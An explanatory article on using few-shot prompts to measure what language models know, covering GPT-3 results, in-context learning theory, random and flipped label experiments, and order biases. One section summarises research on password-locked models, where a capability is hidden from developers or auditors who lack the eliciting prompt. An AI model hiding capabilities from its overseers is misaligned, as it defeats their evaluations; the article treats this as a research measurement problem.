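# Few-shot prompts as a test of what language models know: how the method works and where it misleads

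## How a few-shot prompt is used to question a language model

A few-shot prompt gives a language model several worked examples of a task, followed by a new question of the same kind. Researchers use such prompts to find out what a model can do and what information it has stored, because a model that answers a plain question badly will often answer it well after a few examples. The method became common after 2020, when OpenAI described its model GPT-3. Its main difficulty is that a right answer may come partly from the model and partly from the examples, and researchers can't tell from the answer alone how much each contributed.

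### What the model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce a longer passage, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The user can change how the program picks by setting the "temperature". At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same input gives the same output. At higher temperatures, it draws tokens at random and sometimes picks unlikely ones.

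The probabilities depend on the input and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A base model is trained only to continue text. Given a single question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, because some documents, such as quiz sheets, are lists of questions. Chat models such as ChatGPT are trained further to answer as an assistant. This is a form of fine-tuning, which is any additional training that changes an existing model's weights.

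A prompt alters no weights. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the parameters of a deployed model as "frozen". Examples affect an answer only by standing in the input, and their effect ends when the input does. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, called this in-context learning. A short few-shot prompt might read:

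```
What is the capital of France? Paris
What is the capital of Spain? Madrid
What is the capital of Lithuania? Vilnius
What is the capital of Brazil?
```

The countries come from *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (nostalgebraist, 2020), a pseudonymous blogger's critique of the GPT-3 results. Without the first three lines, "Brasília" is only one of many ways the document might continue, such as with a hint, a joke or another question. With them, the name of a city is by far the most likely continuation, and the model's stored association with Brazil determines which city. Researchers can also question a model without having it write anything. For multiple-choice questions, Brown and colleagues used log-probability scoring, comparing the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the fixed options. They usually compared them per token so that long options weren't penalized.

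### From zero examples to many

GPT-3 was a base model with 175 billion weights, and Brown and colleagues tested it on more than two dozen datasets. In the zero-shot condition, the model got an instruction and no examples. In the one-shot condition, it also got a single example. In the few-shot condition, it got as many examples as would fit into its context window, the longest input it accepts. The window held 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. Fine-tuning a model for one task typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Later models accept far longer inputs, and a prompt with hundreds or thousands of examples is now called many-shot.

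Some of GPT-3's scores, in per cent correct:

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

The weights are the same in every column. With examples in the prompt, the score on WebQuestions nearly tripled, though GPT-3 had no access to documents. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike those in GPT-3's training data, and that the examples let it adapt.

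In LAMBADA, the right answer is always the last word of a sentence. The passage alone doesn't show that the sentence ends there, so the model also gives probability to words that would continue it. Examples in fill-in-the-blank form remove that uncertainty. Models did worse with one such example than with none, perhaps because they needed several to recognise the pattern. A longer prompt therefore doesn't always give a more accurate measure of what a model knows.

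Chat models depend less on examples. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, models trained with human feedback can answer a direct question or follow a direct instruction fairly reliably, without careful prompt design.

### The quarrel over GPT-3's bad answers

Outside testers got access to GPT-3 in mid-2020 and soon disagreed about what its failures meant. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker (2020) started every session with the question-and-answer prompt that OpenAI suggested. The prompt contained five examples, all sensible questions with true answers, such as who won the 1995 World Series. GPT-3 did well on trivia but badly on nonsense questions. When asked how many eyes the sun has, it answered one, and when asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered two.

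The prompt may explain these answers, which look like ignorance. Every question in its five examples gets a confident reply, and a text predictor that continues this pattern will reply confidently to the sixth. Lacker pointed out that the prompt contained no nonsense questions and linked to other people's prompts that handled them. Arram Sabeti (2020), in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, concluded more generally that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work. Sabeti had GPT-3 begin a story under one fixed title and changed only the sentence above it. The prose was better when that sentence described the story as award-winning, and there were more spelling mistakes when it described the story as coming from a fan-fiction site. The writer Gwern made the same point, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," which is quoted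 in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion on the website MetaFilter.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis remained sceptical, arguing in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". They based the article on 157 trials, which *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports in full, with their settings. They designed the questions to be hard and dropped those that a game built on GPT-3 answered reasonably. The results therefore show that GPT-3 can fail at commonsense reasoning, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

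*Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed the ways in which casual users fooled themselves by selecting results. They retried until they got a good answer, trimmed the output, and shared the interesting transcripts. A commenter replied that critics did the reverse, and that at temperature zero an unlucky prompt would produce the same wrong answer every time, even where another setting would nearly always produce the right one.

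Davis (2022) tested a claim that GPT-3 could tell sense from nonsense if the prompt gave it a stock phrase, "yo be real", for answering nonsensical questions. Davis added "I don't know" as a permitted answer, along with three examples. With this prompt, GPT-3 dismissed as nonsense the meaningful question of whether there are as many muses as planets, and answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Of the questions it did answer, it got five right and two wrong. Davis had suspected that the prompt taught the model to separate the ordinary from the unusual, and the muses result fits that suspicion, though the sample is tiny. The "I don't know" replies were still informative, because when Davis reran a subset of those questions with the original prompt, which did not offer that option, GPT-3 answered them incorrectly.

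The other experiment, *A one-question Turing test for GPT-3*, also on LessWrong, asked what food one would use to prop a book open, and why. Given only the question, GPT-3 suggested a banana, because it is very brown, and ravioli, because it would be hard to turn the page. Framing the question as conversation at a party helped a little. Then a commenter changed the ending to "why would that work?", and GPT-3 suggested a can of food, whose weight would hold the pages. A second commenter also got the can, on the first try, using a prompt that described an experiment on common sense and included a friend's sensible answer to a similar puzzle.

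The second commenter tentatively thought that GPT-3 had understood the matter all along. A reply objected that the original question had tested whether the model would grasp the context unaided, while the longer prompt implied a different kind of document, gave the model more computation to work with, and used an example to fix the form of the answer. Both had a point, because the model supplied the can of food, which appears nowhere in the question, but the requirement to give a mechanism came from the prompt. The commenters had not agreed on what "can do it" meant.

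### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines what it means for a model to have a capability. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. Whether it does so often depends heavily on the prompt. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. A capability the model possesses is *hidden* from anyone, such as a developer or auditor, who does not know a prompt that brings it out.

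With these words most of the GPT-3 quarrel comes apart into claims that do not conflict. Lacker showed that GPT-3 did not exhibit the rejection of nonsense under one prompt. Gwern and Sabeti were talking about possession, which one good prompt can establish. To deny possession, a sceptic would have to show that every reasonable prompt fails, and nobody can try them all. (The definition also leaves out abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, a deliberate choice, since it aims at what a person with no access to the weights could get from the model.)

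The word "reasonable" is essential to this definition. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating single words from French to English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not, because a model that had never seen French could score perfectly by looking up each word. The score would measure only its ability to look words up. Without the word "reasonable", any model that can copy from its input would count as having every capability whose answers fit in the prompt.

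A few-shot prompt can show a language model what the task is, but it can also supply the answer. Suppose a prompt lists twenty French words with their English equivalents. If the test word is on the list, the prompt has supplied the answer. Otherwise, the list does little more than establish that the task is translation. Whether a prompt is reasonable therefore depends on the question. This is harder to judge when the examples follow a rule that also applies to new cases, because the model may be able to work out the rule from the prompt.

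### What the examples contribute

Sometimes the examples only show the model which of its existing abilities to use. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argue that this is the main function of examples in GPT-3, and call it task location. Their evidence is that simple prompts with no examples could match or beat few-shot ones, which would be odd if the model were learning the task from the examples. nostalgebraist made a related point about arithmetic, for which the GPT-3 paper used 50 examples. Someone who can add hardly needs 50 sums to see that the task is addition, and it is hard to say what new information the last one provides.

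A model can also learn something new from a prompt. In one test, OpenAI defined an invented verb, to "farduddle", as jumping up and down very fast, and asked GPT-3 for a sentence using it. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited and started doing "crazy farduddles". The word's meaning can only have come from the prompt, while the grammar and the other details came from the model. Brown and colleagues left open how much of few-shot performance was learning and how much was recognition. They expected the mix to vary by task, since the ability to translate must come from training, while the ability to use made-up words probably does not. Researchers now call the two processes task learning and task recognition.

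The examples may also give away part of the answer. In *How to Query Language Models?*, Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) asked BERT, an older kind of language model that fills a blank in a sentence, to complete "Rodmarton is a". Rodmarton is a village in south-west England. With no example, BERT's top answer was "farmer", at 3.9 per cent. After an unrelated example about an airport, "town" came first at 16.9 per cent and "village" second at 14.7. After "Nantmor is a village", the probability of "village" rose to 75.5 per cent. The airport example does not contain the answer, so the information that shifted BERT's answer from "farmer" to a type of settlement was already in the model, though it may have been only a learned association with how English place names sound. The Nantmor example gives the answer directly, and the method chose it because BERT's internal representations of the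 two names were similar, and similar subjects often share an answer.

Adding examples to a prompt makes a reader less likely to underestimate what a model knows, but more likely to overestimate it. Reading 75.5 per cent as BERT's confidence about Rodmarton is an overestimate, because it credits the model with what the prompt supplied. Judging BERT only by its answer to the bare sentence, "farmer", leaves out any knowledge that the sentence failed to elicit. Treating 14.4 per cent on WebQuestions as the extent of GPT-3's knowledge is the same mistake.

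### The lower-bound argument

Most researchers who test a model's knowledge of facts by prompting treat the score as a lower bound on how many facts it has stored. Adolphs and colleagues reason that any given prompt may be a poor way to ask for a fact, so a model may have stored more facts than it gets right, and better wording can only bring the score closer to the true figure. The score is a lower bound if the model has stored every fact it gets right.

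The claim that S is contained in K is an assumption, and it fails when the prompt supplies an answer, because a fact that the model merely copied from an example belongs to S but not to K. The bound therefore holds only if the prompt leaves the answer out. This applies Greenblatt and colleagues' requirement of a "reasonable" prompt to one fact at a time.

A model can also guess a fact correctly without knowing it, even when the prompt contains no examples. Without examples, BERT's larger version named the right birthplace for 16.1 per cent of the people in one dataset, and adding ten examples lowered the figure to 11.5. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that many of the original correct answers came from names, because BERT tends to predict that a person with an Italian-sounding name is Italian. If so, the higher score was the less accurate measure of what BERT knew. Trying more prompts does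 not solve this problem, because with enough of them a model that guesses will produce almost any short answer once, and a tally that counts a fact as stored whenever a single prompt succeeds will include those guesses. Requiring a model to respond well across representative inputs under the same prompt gives some protection against lucky guesses, but none against a bias that happens to produce the right answers.

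## How examples change a model's answer

A prompt that contains the answer is easy to spot, but examples more often change an answer without containing it, so testers need some idea of how examples work. According to the best-known account, they serve as evidence of which task is being done in the text. Other researchers have challenged that account by using examples with wrong answers, and their results offer a rough way to estimate how much of a correct answer came from training and how much from the prompt.

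### Examples as evidence about the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains the effect of examples by starting with the training data. Most documents keep to one subject and one form. A short online biography, for instance, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model must infer from the words so far what sort of document it is continuing. In this account, a few-shot prompt relies on the same ability. The lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" are signs that the text pairs names with nationalities, and when "Marie Curie was" follows them, GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

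Written as a formula, the probability of an answer is a sum over all the tasks t that the text might be carrying out:

```
P(answer | prompt) = Σ_t  P(answer | t, question) × P(t | prompt)
```

The vertical bar means "given". P(answer | t, question) is the probability that the model would give the answer if the task were certain to be t. P(t | prompt) is the probability of task t given the examples. Bayes' rule calculates it by multiplying the task's prior probability, which reflects how common the task is in the training text, by the probability that the task would produce these examples. It then rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the tasks add up to one.

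Suppose that only two tasks are possible, giving nationalities and giving occupations ("Marie Curie was a physicist"), with prior probabilities of 5 and 95 per cent. The odds in favour of the nationality task then start at 1 to 19. If each example in the prompt is four times as likely under the nationality task as under the occupation task, each one multiplies those odds by four. For the last column, assume that the model would answer "Polish" 90 per cent of the time if the nationality task had a probability of 100 per cent, and 2 per cent of the time if the occupation task did.

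| Examples | Odds | Probability of the nationality task | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% | 6% |
| 1 | 4 to 19 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 16 to 19 | 46% | 42% |
| 3 | 64 to 19 | 77% | 70% |
| 4 | 256 to 19 | 93% | 84% |

The model's information about Marie Curie is the same in every row, and only the probability of the task changes. More examples raise the probability of "Polish" towards 90 per cent but never past it. If real models worked this way, examples could reveal what training had stored but could not add to it, and the lower-bound argument depends on that.

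Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified world. In it, each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a statistical process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step, and the language model has learned the mixture of these processes perfectly. The proof is hard because prompts look unlike training documents. A biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", for example. They showed that the prediction still approaches the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more information about the task than the abrupt jumps between examples remove. The questions in the examples carry some of this information too, so longer examples help. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, used a different mathematical framework and also concluded that in-context learning mostly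 consists of identifying a task.

### What the account leaves out

The proof assumes that the task in the prompt is one of those in the training data. If a task has a prior probability of zero, no number of examples can raise it. GPT-3's use of the invented verb "farduddle" therefore fits the account only if "use a newly defined word" counts as a task from training. That seems reasonable, but if tasks can be this broad, the account is compatible with almost any result, and a tester can no longer use it to work out which answers the prompt could have supplied.

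The Bayesian account also describes an ideal predictor. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, a 2026 paper on Hume and causal learning, points out that Xie and colleagues did not prove a theorem about arbitrary prompts in ordinary language, although small models trained on controlled tasks come close to exact Bayesian predictions. Large models fail some basic checks. A model that generates more data points and adds them to its prompt gains no new information, so its next prediction should stay the same on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using synthetic data from a known source. Predictions met this requirement over short continuations but drifted over longer ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) reported that language models generally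 violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt.

The order of the examples can also change a model's answer. It should not affect a Bayesian learner that treats its examples as interchangeable, because such a learner multiplies their likelihoods, and the product is the same in any order. For *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) gave models equal numbers of examples with correct and reversed labels, in different orders. The predictions leaned towards whichever kind came nearer the question.

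Some researchers no longer look for a single procedure behind in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, a 2025 paper, treats a model as learning different strategies under different training conditions, each well suited to the training data and the model's computing limits. The Bayesian calculation is still useful for working out which way an example should push an answer, and researchers who study personas use it for that purpose. The toy percentages don't predict what a particular model will do.

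### Random labels

If the examples mainly identify a task, then wrong answers in them should do limited harm, because the questions, the format and the range of possible answers still point to the task. In the toy case, suppose that wrong answers cut the evidence in each example from a factor of four to a factor of two. Eight examples with wrong answers would then provide as much evidence as four with correct answers.

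Researchers usually test this on classification, where each answer is a label from a short list. With film reviews and the labels "positive" and "negative", they compare four kinds of prompt:

| Labels in the examples | "A joy from start to finish" | "Two hours I want back" | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | Prior knowledge and the pairings |
| Random | a coin toss | a coin toss | Prior knowledge |
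| Abstract | 1 | 0 | The pairings, to link each symbol to a class |
| Flipped | negative | positive | Prior knowledge or the pairings, which conflict |

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, compared correct labels with random ones on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 examples in the prompt. They used six models, from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. They tested each model with "direct" scoring, which compares the probability of each label given the text, and "channel" scoring, which compares the probability of the text given each label. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still beat prompts with no examples.

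Other changes lowered performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the questions in the examples with sentences from an unrelated source, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points with direct scoring, but by almost nothing with channel scoring. Using more than eight examples hardly helped. They interpreted these results to mean that the examples work largely by showing what the inputs look like, which labels exist and how the two are laid out together, and that the model gets the link between a particular text and its label from something other than the examples.

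For someone testing what a model has learned in training, that is encouraging. A coin toss can't teach a model which reviews are favourable, so a high score after random labels must rest on something the model already had. (Some researchers use random-label prompts on base models for just this reason, to draw out judgements of truth without teaching them.)

The averages hid a good deal, however. Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the experiment with direct scoring on 17 classification datasets and looked at each dataset separately. They defined two measures. "Sensitivity" is the slope of a straight line fitted to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels in the prompt. The other, the ground-truth label effect ratio or GLER, is the share of the benefit from examples that depends on the labels being right:

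```
GLER = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels)
       ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no examples)
```

Suppose a model scores 50 per cent with no examples, 65 with randomly labelled examples and 70 with correctly labelled ones. Correct labels account for 5 of the 20 points gained, or a quarter, and the other three quarters came from the rest of the prompt.

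The average sensitivity was about 0.31, so going from entirely correct to entirely wrong labels would lower the model's score by about 31 points. Sensitivity varied widely, reaching 0.815 on one hate-speech dataset and falling slightly below zero on a few others. Min and colleagues had themselves seen a drop of nearly 10 per cent when GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, classified texts after examples that were all wrong. Yoo and colleagues also found that on most of the datasets with the lowest sensitivity, the model barely beat guessing in the first place.

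That last finding can mislead testers. Random labels may leave a score unchanged because the model relies on what it learned in training, or because it can't do the task and scores at chance with any labels. Only a model that does clearly better than chance with random labels has shown prior knowledge.

### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two processes their current names and measured them separately. In their definition, task recognition needs only the questions and labels in the prompt, not how they are paired, while task learning picks up a new mapping from the pairs. Random labels prevent task learning but not task recognition, so the score with random labels measures recognition. To measure learning, they removed any task description and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols.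 They assigned these to classes afresh for every prompt, because even digits carry associations from training, such as "0" with "negative".

The experiments covered 16 classification datasets and three families of model, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, with 350 million to 175 billion weights. Even the smallest GPT-3 model showed some task recognition, scoring about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labelled examples. But random-label scores stayed roughly flat as the models grew and the prompts got longer. With abstract labels, small models barely improved as examples were added, while large models improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. Abstract-label scores rose more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

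This explains part of the dispute over random labels. Min and colleagues mostly used models with 13 billion weights or fewer and prompts with 16 examples, and in that range the gap between correct and random labels is small. Kossen and colleagues added that accuracy misses smaller effects, because it changes only when a different label becomes the most probable, so they measured the probabilities themselves. For the largest Llama 2 model, random labels lowered the probability of the right answer on all nine of their datasets. On film reviews, the average drop in log-probability was 0.51, equivalent to multiplying the right label's probability by about 0.6.

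They also built a task that could not have been in any model's training data. Two of them took private messages they had sent each other and tested whether models could identify who wrote each one. Almost every model did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The models may well have learned in training how to tell authors apart in general, but the information about how these two people write must have come from the prompt.

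If a model only needs the examples to recognize the task, its answer comes from its weights, which is what the tester wants to measure. Learning from the examples is a confound, because the answer may then reflect the examples alone. The authorship test shows that a model can extract a usable rule from examples even when nobody has stated it. This risk grows with the quality of the model and the length of the prompt. A small model is unlikely to learn much from eight examples, but a large model given several hundred could acquire the knowledge the tester is looking for during the test itself.

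Task recognition and task learning are harder to separate than their names suggest. When a model sorts film reviews into "0" and "1", it must get the assignment of digits from the prompt, but its ability to detect praise surely comes from training, since sixteen reviews give it little to learn that from. Pan and colleagues concede that a model may be mapping abstract labels back onto concepts it already had, which would be an advanced form of recognition. A good score with abstract labels is therefore ambiguous. On film reviews, it probably shows that the model is using a stored concept under a new name, whereas the model had no suitable concept stored for the private messages.

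Later work gives some support to treating task recognition and task learning as distinct processes. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested versions of models saved at different points in training. Scores with random labels and with abstract labels often moved in opposite directions from one version to the next, in some models more than half the time. This competition was generally weaker in larger models. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two processes to different attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones.

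### Flipped labels

Unlike random labels, which carry no information about the right answer, flipped labels consistently point to the wrong one. If the prompt labels every favourable review "negative", a model relying on its training will still label a new favourable review "positive", while a model following the prompt will label it "negative".

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped labels in this way on two-class datasets, using 16 examples per class, and graded the answers against the true labels. Small models' answers changed little. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with correct examples to 22.5 per cent with flipped ones. Reversing every answer would have lowered its accuracy to 9.7 per cent, so the flipped examples reversed most of its answers. The researchers concluded that the ability to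 override prior knowledge emerges as models get larger.

Size can't be the whole explanation. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to about chance, and Wei and colleagues classed it as "small" because it behaved like the smaller models. Instruction tuning also mattered. Google's base model PaLM dropped as low as 31 per cent, but versions of PaLM fine-tuned to follow instructions never fell clearly below chance. These versions were better than the base models at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", but worse at learning to label praise "negative". *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, also from 2023, describes a partial remedy. Fine-tuning on examples with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, although the training contained none.

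The Bayesian account predicts that enough flipped examples should make a model adopt the reversed task completely. Suppose that task starts at odds of a million to one against, and each example again favours it by a factor of four. Ten examples would bring the odds to about even, and five more would make them about a thousand to one in favour. Kossen and colleagues found that this complete switch didn't happen. The models, including small ones, followed flipped labels well enough to beat chance, but their confidence levelled off below what they reached with correct labels, and telling them that the labels were flipped did not close the gap. Contrary examples seem to weaken the influence of associations from training without removing it.

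Newer tests on small open models also find this pull, but differ on how strong it is. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using up to eight examples. On one set of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.5 per cent after eight correctly labelled examples and 47.4 per cent after eight with flipped labels. Krishna Kumar concluded that such models cannot flip their labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. Judging by accuracy instead, Llama followed its training about half the time and the prompt about half the time after eight flipped examples. It had lost only 5 to 10 points after one, and more examples might have moved it further towards the flipped labels.

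On one of the datasets, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, even examples with flipped labels helped. The model scored 40.6 per cent with no examples, 71.6 with flipped labels and 78.4 with correct ones. Evidently the examples helped in some way apart from their labels, perhaps by correcting a bias towards one of the two answers. A tester who saw only the rise from 40.6 to 78.4 might think the model had learned the task from the prompt.

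Other recent results show that small models can sometimes follow a flip. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, a 2025 comparison of model designs, models with little more than a billion weights learned flipped tasks from examples. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that a model with 8 billion weights follows flipped answers on tasks with a fixed set of answers when the examples include step-by-step reasoning. But in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone did very badly and fine-tuning did much better when "yes" and "no" were swapped in a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start.

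A flip test roughly measures how strongly a model holds an association, but not whether the association is true. If the model resists the flip, its answers have a source outside the prompt, which could as easily be a widespread misconception as a fact. If the model follows the flip, it still has the knowledge, since it answers correctly after correct examples.

### Where false examples do their damage

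Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for that knowledge inside the model. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which adds to an internal representation, and then turns the final representation into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, a technique from the blogger nostalgebraist, applies that last step to an earlier layer's representation to get a provisional answer. Halawi and colleagues used it on fourteen text-classification datasets, with up to 40 examples in the prompt. In the misleading prompts, the examples consistently gave each class the label of another class.

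In the early layers it made no difference whether the labels were right. Then, at a "critical layer" that was nearly the same for every dataset, the two cases parted. With correct labels accuracy went on rising, and with false ones it fell from there to the end. The researchers called this overthinking. To find the cause, they switched off different parts of the later layers. For GPT-J, the average accuracies in per cent were:

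| Parts switched off after layer 16 | Correct labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 37.4 |
| Everything | 64.0 | 47.7 |
| Attention heads only | 64.5 | 47.6 |
| Everything except the attention heads | 65.8 | 38.0 |

Late attention heads account for almost all of the recoverable loss. Some of them attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. Switching off five such heads closed 38.9 per cent of the gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones, averaged over the datasets, and had a negligible effect when the examples were correct.

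Halawi and colleagues conjectured that a misled model has the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one. Their results partly support this. When GPT-J was misled, its middle layers scored 47.7 per cent, which was better than its output but far below the 65.5 per cent it reached with correct examples. In GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers recovered less than 3 points. With correct examples, removing the late attention heads lowered GPT-J's score by only a point, so copying labels from the prompt had contributed little to its correct answers on these tasks.

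Current chat models are more capable than earlier ones but still copy errors in their input. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put a wrong answer into a conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and then asked the same question again. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38 per cent in mathematics and 40 per cent in coding. In smaller open models, the loss grew by at least another 14 per cent as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. This is a harsher test than a few-shot prompt with false labels, because the model sees a wrong answer to the same question it has to answer.

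Even correct examples can lower a score. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in their examples and adjusted the answers to match, so every example was still correct. Accuracy could still fall substantially, especially in smaller models and on harder problems. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes one way this happens in models that reason at length before answering. When an example shares much of its wording with the question, the model may treat them as the same problem and copy the example's intermediate steps or even its conclusion.

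### Recognition or learning in a current model

The label experiments of 2022 and 2023 used models that are now old, on tasks common in training data, such as labelling film reviews. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, applied the same logic to newer open models and to a question that no model could have learned to answer from text. While a model processed a sentence, they disturbed its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They used either dropout, which sets a random selection of the numbers to zero, or Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to each. Then they asked the model which one they had used.

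Without examples, most models struggled, and only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B got better at identifying both disturbances as the disturbances grew stronger. When given up to nine pairs of examples, each a disturbed sentence followed by its correct label, most models improved, and three of the eight passed 75 per cent. This improvement alone does not show whether the examples sharpened a connection the model already had between the word "dropout" and the sensation-like signal in its activations, or taught it to attach an arbitrary name to a new signal.

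To separate these, Fornasiere and colleagues swapped the labels, calling dropout "noise" and noise "dropout". If the words were mere names, the swap should make no difference. The two Qwen models did learn the swapped names, but less well than the right ones. Some disturbance might favour one word over another regardless of meaning, so the researchers repeated the swap with labels such as "X" and "Y". With these labels, swapping had a much smaller effect on Qwen3-32B, and the direction of the effect depended on which disturbance was stronger. The synonyms "masking" and "jitter" gave results like those for the original words. The meaning of the labels evidently made a difference, and the model can only have got that meaning from training.

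Gemma4-31B gave the most interesting result for elicitation. Without examples, its answers showed no clear sign that it could tell which disturbance was which. With examples, it too learned the correct labels somewhat better than the swapped ones, though the pattern was weaker than in Qwen3-32B. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the examples may have exposed a connection too faint to appear in response to a plain question. Accuracy with correct labels could not have shown this by itself, because learning from the prompt would have raised it anyway. The evidence is the difference in accuracy between correct and swapped labels, compared with the same difference for meaningless labels.

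## The choice, order and layout of the examples

Wrong or swapped labels give the model false information, but a few-shot prompt can also change the model's answer when every label is correct. The answer can depend on which examples the tester picks, which comes last, and even whether a colon follows the word "answer", although none of this gives the model any information about the question. A tester who overlooks these effects may conclude that a model lacks knowledge when a bad layout caused the error, or credit it with knowledge when the prompt already favoured the right answer.

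### Biases towards particular answers

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested GPT-3 on the same tasks with many different prompts. For one task, labelling film reviews "positive" or "negative", they drew ten sets of four examples and tried every order of each set. With the version of GPT-3 that has 2.7 billion weights, reordering the examples could move accuracy from 54.3 per cent, barely better than random guessing, to 93.4 per cent. With only two examples, accuracy was 88.5 per cent when a negative review of a Disney sequel came before a positive review of an independent film, and 51.3 per cent when the order was reversed.

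They traced much of this variation to three biases. One is majority-label bias, a tendency to give whichever answer is most frequent in the examples. It explains why a single example can be worse than none. On DBPedia, a test with 14 topics to choose from, accuracy fell from 36.0 per cent with no examples to 25.9 per cent with one, because the model often repeated the label of that example. On LAMA, a test of factual knowledge such as birthplaces, 50.2 per cent of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although a repeat was correct for only 24.7 per cent of the questions. At least a quarter of its answers were therefore wrong repeats.

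Recency bias favours answers near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the majority. After three positive reviews and then one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90 per cent of new reviews negative. On LAMA, it repeated the answers of the first two examples about 8 percentage points too often, and those of the third and fourth 14.3 and 16.1 points too often. (Kossen and colleagues saw a similar pull when they mixed correct and reversed labels.)

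Common-token bias is a model's tendency to favour words that are frequent in its training text. The model tended to answer "America" when the right answer was a rarely mentioned place. On DBPedia, it chose the topic "book" eleven times as often as "artist", although the two were equally common in the test. This bias comes from training, but the tester influences it by choosing the label words.

The choice, order and layout of the examples can each raise a score as well as lower it. If a tester checks twenty true statements with a prompt whose last few examples are all labelled "true", a model with no relevant knowledge could get most of them right by repeating that label. The tester can detect this bias from the score only if the test also includes false statements. Opinion questions have no right answers, so the tester can't detect the bias from a score at all.

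Zhao and colleagues found that the combined effect is usually a simple shift in the probabilities. With one of their prompts, the model gave "positive" a high probability for nearly every review, but a higher one for good reviews than for bad ones. The usual rule, which picks "positive" whenever its probability exceeds 50 per cent, therefore produced many errors. Raising the cut-off to 68 per cent gave an accuracy of 94 per cent, which shows that the model could tell the reviews apart despite the errors it made with this prompt under the usual rule.

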